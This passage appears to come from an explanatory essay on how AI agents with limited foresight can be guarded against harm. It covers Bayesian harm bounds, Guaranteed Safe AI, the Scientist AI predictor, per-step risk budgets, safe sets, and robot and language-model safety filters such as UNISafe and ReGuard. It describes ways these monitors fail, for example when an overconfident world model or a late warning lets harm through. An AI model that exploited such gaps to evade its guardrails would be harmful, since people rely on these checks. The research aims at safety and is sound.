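Since the copy was exact, inaccurate predictions can't explain these losses. Qian and colleagues found that agents often misread the results, or kept simulating and replanning without making progress. The test procedure may also have contributed, because each simulation used one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer for real actions. Agents succeeded less often on tasks where they ran more simulations, but this alone doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, since agents may simulate more when a task is hard.

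Some newer models also rarely request optional forecasts. In Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one, and Gemini-3.7-Flash did so in 16% of runs. It is therefore worth recording how often an agent requests a forecast and what it does with the answer, as well as whether the forecast is right.

### Forecasting contests

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In its spring 2026 contest, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions and found only a small gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result when comparing AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting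 records.

These forecasting contests don't measure whether an agent can foresee the effects of its own actions. An AI system that predicts Tesla's deliveries has no influence on them and isn't asked how its actions could change them. An agent about to delete a folder has to compare what would happen if it deleted the folder with what would happen if it didn't. It also has to notice, without being asked, that the folder matters, whereas contest organizers choose the questions for the system.

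## Checking actions for harm when foresight is limited

A guardrail can correctly predict everything as far ahead as its forecasts are reliable and still approve an action that causes harm a day beyond that point. An agent therefore needs a sound way to check for harm within that period and a way to guard against harm that might come after it.

### Bounding the risk when several theories fit the data

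An agent's records may fit several theories of how the world works, and those theories may differ on whether an action is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that expert, but the committee's highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the true risk.

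Their method takes the most pessimistic estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

1. Give each theory a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The result is the theory's posterior probability.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable, with posteriors p₁, p₂ and so on. Keep theory n if pₙ ≥ α(p₁ + … + pₙ), where α is a cutoff between 0 and 1.
3. Take the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts, and block the action if it exceeds a set limit.

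| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

In this invented example, the average prediction, weighted by probability, is 2.6%. Setting α = 0.1 excludes theory C and gives a bound of 2%, while setting α = 0.04 includes it and gives a bound of 40%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the bound. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0005. In practice nobody knows the true theory's prior, and if nobody thought of that theory, its prior is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

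One test of the method used a simple game where an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and loses if a reward is large enough to cause an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely lost but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, so the bound had no clear practical advantage in this game.

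In the worked example, harm depends only on the next state. The harm can also be defined as "a flood within six months", but each theory then has to predict the chance of a flood over that period. Beyond the reliable horizon, even a correct theory can give little more than the usual frequency of floods. If that frequency is 3% and the limit on the probability of harm is 1%, the guardrail will block every action, including doing nothing.

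### Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't. The main difficulty is building the world model, which has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including delayed harm.

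One answer the proposal gives to the objection that chaos makes an accurate enough world model impossible is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

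Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an agent could succeed by repeatedly correcting its course, as a good pinball player does. An AI can also cause accidents without any foresight. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people examine those assumptions.

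The Scientist AI proposal, led by Yoshua Bengio, separates prediction from action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it doesn't just learn to repeat what people say. The predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

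The predictor can serve as a guardrail by comparing the chance of harm if the system releases an output with the chance if it withholds it:

increase in risk = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

Here logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold. A 3% risk of flooding that exists anyway no longer blocks every output, because it appears in both terms. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the logit, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000.

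Under the main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot can only cause the harm if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use independence only as an illustration, and a single shared mistake could produce many of these errors at once. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice.

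The theorem is mainly about hidden goals. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the kind a short forecast horizon produces. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice.

### Why a limit on each step isn't enough

If each step independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

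If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm occurring at least once is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. In the explosion game, a 10% chance of losing at each step gives a 93% chance of losing within 25 steps.

Keeping the total chance of harm below 1% over 1,000 independent steps requires a limit of about 0.001% per step. A developer can instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole job, subtract each action's estimated risk, and stop the agent when the budget runs out. The total chance of harm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step, whether or not the steps are independent.

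The estimates have to be accurate at that scale, which is hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 independent trials with no harm. If the estimates come from a model that leaves out a hazard, the budget won't account for it either.

The 2026 guardrail has the same problem. If 100 outputs each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and these increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. A risk of one in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%, though no single output raised it much. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They state that the per-output check doesn't ensure that the deployment stays within this limit, so developers have to verify this separately or assume it.

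Even a carefully maintained harm budget includes only the harm that the forecasts cover. An action can carry no immediate risk and still leave the agent in a state where harm is unavoidable.

### Safe sets and the one-step check

A *safe set* contains the states from which some available policy can avoid harm from then on. To calculate it, engineers define a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative when harm occurs. The safety value of a state s is

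V(s) = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest margin from now on

If V(s) is zero or more, at least one policy keeps the margin from ever becoming negative, so s is in the safe set. The policy that achieves V(s) also serves as an emergency fallback.

The check during operation then has to predict only one step:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action will lead to.
2. If that state is in the safe set, allow the action.
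3. Otherwise, carry out the fallback policy's action.

From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the agent in the set. An agent that starts there can therefore stay there indefinitely while looking only one step ahead, because whoever calculated the set has already worked out the long-range consequences. If the next state is partly random, the agent needs an action whose possible next states are all in the set, or it has to accept some risk of leaving.

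For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, stops in 20/5 = 4 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres. If an obstacle is 70 metres ahead, the car can drive on for another second, because it will still have 50 metres left. It then has to brake, because another second of driving would leave only 30 metres. It stops 10 metres short of the obstacle.

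A check that only covered collisions in the next second would let the car continue until it was 10 metres from the obstacle. The car would then brake and hit it at about 17 metres per second.

Even on a journey that lasts for hours, a car that can stop in four seconds needs to forecast only four seconds ahead from when it starts braking, or five if it checks once a second. This assumes the car is safe once it has stopped. If it might stop on a level crossing, the forecast also has to cover the next train. The car also needs an accurate estimate of its braking force, because if a wet road halves that force, the car needs 8 seconds and 80 metres to stop.

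The rule for holding extra water at Lake Mendocino works in a similar way. Releasing the full 11,650 acre-feet at the rate used earlier would take almost four days, which is within the five days that dry forecasts cover well. A safe set protects only against the harms included in its margin, so a water level low enough to be safe from flooding may still lead to a shortage in September.

### Robot filters that use world models

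Engineers can calculate the safe set of a simple car from its equations of motion. For a robot that relies on cameras, researchers train a neural network to estimate V from rollouts in a learned world model. If the world model is wrong, the estimate of V can be wrong too.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a dangerous area. When a rollout steered the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such rollouts would learn that driving into the dangerous area was harmless.

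The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. A separate ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe measures how much the networks disagree beyond the randomness they all predict. It sets a cutoff for this disagreement by conformal calibration on held-out runs. The value network then learns to avoid both known failures and predictions whose disagreement exceeds the cutoff.

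In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

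UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The version that did not distinguish randomness from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often, but mostly because it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded runs in which a real robot had knocked over a Jenga tower, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

With a failure rate of 20%, UNISafe is far from guaranteeing safety. Its calibration limits how often it mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses a dangerous one. It also has to start from a familiar, safe state. It relies on disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which can stay low when all the networks are wrong in the same way.

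*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this weakness with a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Ensemble disagreement stayed low on the patch, and the earlier filters, including UNISafe, did not keep the car from hitting an obstacle.

Their own filter uses the errors that the robot can observe while it is working.

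1. After each step, measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation.
2. Use the errors so far to set a radius around the next prediction. The radius tends to grow after errors larger than expected and to shrink otherwise.
3. Search within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is too low, switch to the fallback policy.

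On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal report that, in simulation and on a real robot, their filter led to significantly fewer failures than earlier filters without reducing task completion.

They also prove that the prediction error exceeds the radius no more often than the target rate plus an allowance from calibration and a term that shrinks over time. With a target of 10% and an adaptation rate of 0.05, the shrinking term is 19 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.9 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for short tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true of a car on a new surface.

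The filter can respond to a prediction error only after detecting it. That is soon enough if a slippery patch begins well before the obstacle, but not if the first error sends the robot over an edge.

### Recovery for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language-model agents only block unsafe actions, but refusing to act can itself cause harm, for example if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies safe sets to these agents. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a description of the situation, estimates the safety value of the proposed action, and replaces the action if necessary. The researchers trained ReGuard on outcomes such as collisions, simulated over many steps, rather than on people's judgments of whether a text looked dangerous.

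In a simulated driving task, ReGuard read the car's position and the distances to obstacles as text and chose whether to turn. When it did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A controller trained in a similar way but given the exact state succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It detected the danger in only 56% of the cases where its fallback policy would fail. A guardrail with this fault can let the agent continue until it is too late to avoid the danger.

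Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision. It did little to raise the success rate, even when paired with a fallback policy that drove well by itself, because the warnings came too late for the fallback to help. Without the fallback, the monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because each warning ended the simulation, as if the car had stopped instantly, which a real car can't do.

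The other tests are weaker evidence. In a shopping task, the agent had to bring the cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for ReGuard's model before training. In another task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model, when the driver's intended action seemed unsafe. Safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre in advance, so this experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than to foresee the danger.

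This approach needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. Developers can simulate collisions and spending, but they have no comparable simulator for how an email will affect a company over the next six months.

### Deciding when to observe again

An agent that can't see far ahead can observe again before its forecast becomes unreliable. If observations are limited, it must choose when to make them. Wang tested this on the forty-variable Lorenz-96 system with a fixed number of observations. The same learned model made all the forecasts, and only the time between observations differed. One schedule used an accurate estimate of how fast errors grow, while the other used the dense network's inflated estimate and so observed too often.

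Across 20 training runs, forecasts exceeded the error limit a median of 10% of the time with the accurate schedule and 63% of the time with the other schedule. The rate was lower with the accurate schedule in every run.

An agent with a limited number of observations can do worse by observing more often, because it runs out of them early. Suppose it can make 20 observations in 1,000 steps, and each forecast is reliable for 50 steps. Observing every 50 steps covers the whole period. If the agent thinks its forecasts are reliable for only 15 steps and observes every 15, it makes its last observation at step 285. Its forecasts are unreliable from step 335 onwards, which is about two-thirds of the period.

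A scheduler that adjusted to the errors it observed also caught up, but it needed about three times the budget. Measuring the real horizon first removed most of the gap, but this required extra data. On a ring of coupled pendulums, the dense network's estimate was at least 1.5 times too high in 20 runs, and the accurate estimate had a clear advantage in 17 of them. It had no clear advantage in any of the other ten runs. This supports Wang's explanation that the wrong estimate causes the loss.

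The calculated schedule is also unsafe when the error tolerance is strict. In an earlier test on a smaller version of Lorenz-96, forecasts stayed within a 1% error limit for only about a twentieth of the calculated time, so an agent using that schedule would check far too late. Even a timely check is useful only if the agent can still act on the problem it finds.

### Reversible actions, fixed rules and asking people

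An agent can act without a long forecast if it can undo the action when harm appears. The action has to stay reversible for longer than it takes to notice the harm and respond. For example, an agent can safely move files to a folder that is emptied after 30 days if someone would miss them within a week. If people need the files only for the annual accounts, the files are likely to be deleted before anyone misses them.

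Keeping actions reversible takes storage and time, and sometimes rules out the best option. Making a change for 1% of users first can reveal common problems while few people are affected, but it delays the benefit for everyone else and will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million. Small steps can also add up to something irreversible. For example, a dam operator can close the gates after any release but can't put the water back in the lake.

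An agent can check an action against a fixed rule, such as "never delete the only copy of a file", using only the present state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow guarantees of this kind, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. This guarantee doesn't require predicting what someone would do with the pathogens.

A rule still relies on its writer's forecast of which actions usually turn out badly. The rule can fail when conditions change or the case is unusual, as the dam manual's rule did at Lake Mendocino in 2013. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may also find harmful actions that the rule doesn't mention.

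Deferring to a human supervisor makes sense if the supervisor knows something the agent doesn't, or has the authority to decide which risks are acceptable. But if neither of them can tell what a change will do in six months, the supervisor's approval is no evidence that the change will be safe.

People also have limited time to check an agent's actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and asks a supervisor about 5% of them, answering takes 100 minutes at two minutes per question. If nine in ten questions are false alarms, the supervisor may start approving actions without much thought. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which a car approaching an obstacle doesn't have.

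### Do unforeseeable effects cancel out?

Every action has effects beyond any forecast. Philosophers have debated whether an agent that judges actions by their consequences can ignore them.

James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. This seems the right thing to do, but the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that ordinary actions often have enormous consequences because they affect which people are later born. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so they give us very little reason to think that one action will have better results overall than another. He concludes that our reasons for acting well must come largely from something other than an action's overall results.

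The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out on average. Suppose an action has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and an unforeseeable effect that is equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000. The expected value is still 1, so the action is worth taking. But it makes things better only half the time, which is why Lenman finds the reply unconvincing. He also doubts that ignorance justifies treating the two outcomes as equally likely. Assigning equal probabilities whenever we are ignorant can give contradictory results, depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

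Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we may treat some unforeseeable effects as cancelling out in expectation. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do so just as easily, and no evidence favours either possibility. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness.

Other cases are "complex". A donation that prevents malaria deaths may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments differ in kind, there is no reason to assume that they cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves regards these cases as a real problem for anyone deciding what to do.

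An agent deciding whether to release water from a dam can ignore some unpredictable effects but not others. Releasing water slightly disturbs the air, which in a chaotic atmosphere may change where storms occur months later. Without further evidence, the release is as likely to prevent a particular storm as to cause it, so the agent can leave this effect out. It can't leave out the risk of a water shortage in September, because releasing water makes one more likely even if nobody can predict the rainfall. The agent also can't assume that effects cancel out just because it hasn't looked for them, so failing to consider the shortage wouldn't justify treating the release as safe.

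An action can still cause harm even if its unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out on average. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one may not accept that preventing one death makes up for causing another.

### When no safe fallback is known

The one-step check, blocking and asking for help all depend on the agent having something safe to do instead, and in many situations nobody knows of a safe alternative. Bengio and colleagues say their guardrail needs a separate analysis wherever withholding an output carries its own risk.

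Stopping can be the most dangerous choice. An agent that halts halfway through converting a hospital's patient records may leave some of them unreadable in both the old system and the new one. Similarly, a doctor who withholds a treatment because its effects are uncertain leaves the patient with the disease.

A cautious bound on only one option can then make things worse. Suppose two theories about a treatment are both plausible.

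| | Risk of serious harm with treatment | Risk of serious harm without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10% | 2% |
| Theory B | 1% | 30% |

A guardrail that limits the risk of any action to 5% will block the treatment, because its risk is 10% if theory A is true. But if theory B is true, leaving the patient untreated carries a 30% risk, so the guardrail has to apply the same test to doing nothing. The worst-case risk is lower with treatment (10%) than without it (30%). If theory A is much more probable than theory B, though, the average risk is lower without treatment. Choosing between the worst case and the average depends on how cautious to be, which the data can't determine.

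An agent with limited foresight can still look for an action that gains time or keeps more options open, such as a smaller dose or a temporary copy of the records. It can choose the option with the lowest estimated risk, but it can't claim the option is safe.

An agent can usually deal with a missing fallback more easily before it starts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a backup system that maintains a smaller set of core safety rules. Monitors check whether the main system's assumptions still hold, and switch to the backup if those assumptions are about to fail. For the patient records, the agent could use a copy to test whether it can restore the old system from every stage of the conversion. If it finds a stage from which it can neither finish nor go back, it should ask before it begins, while the records can still be left as they are.
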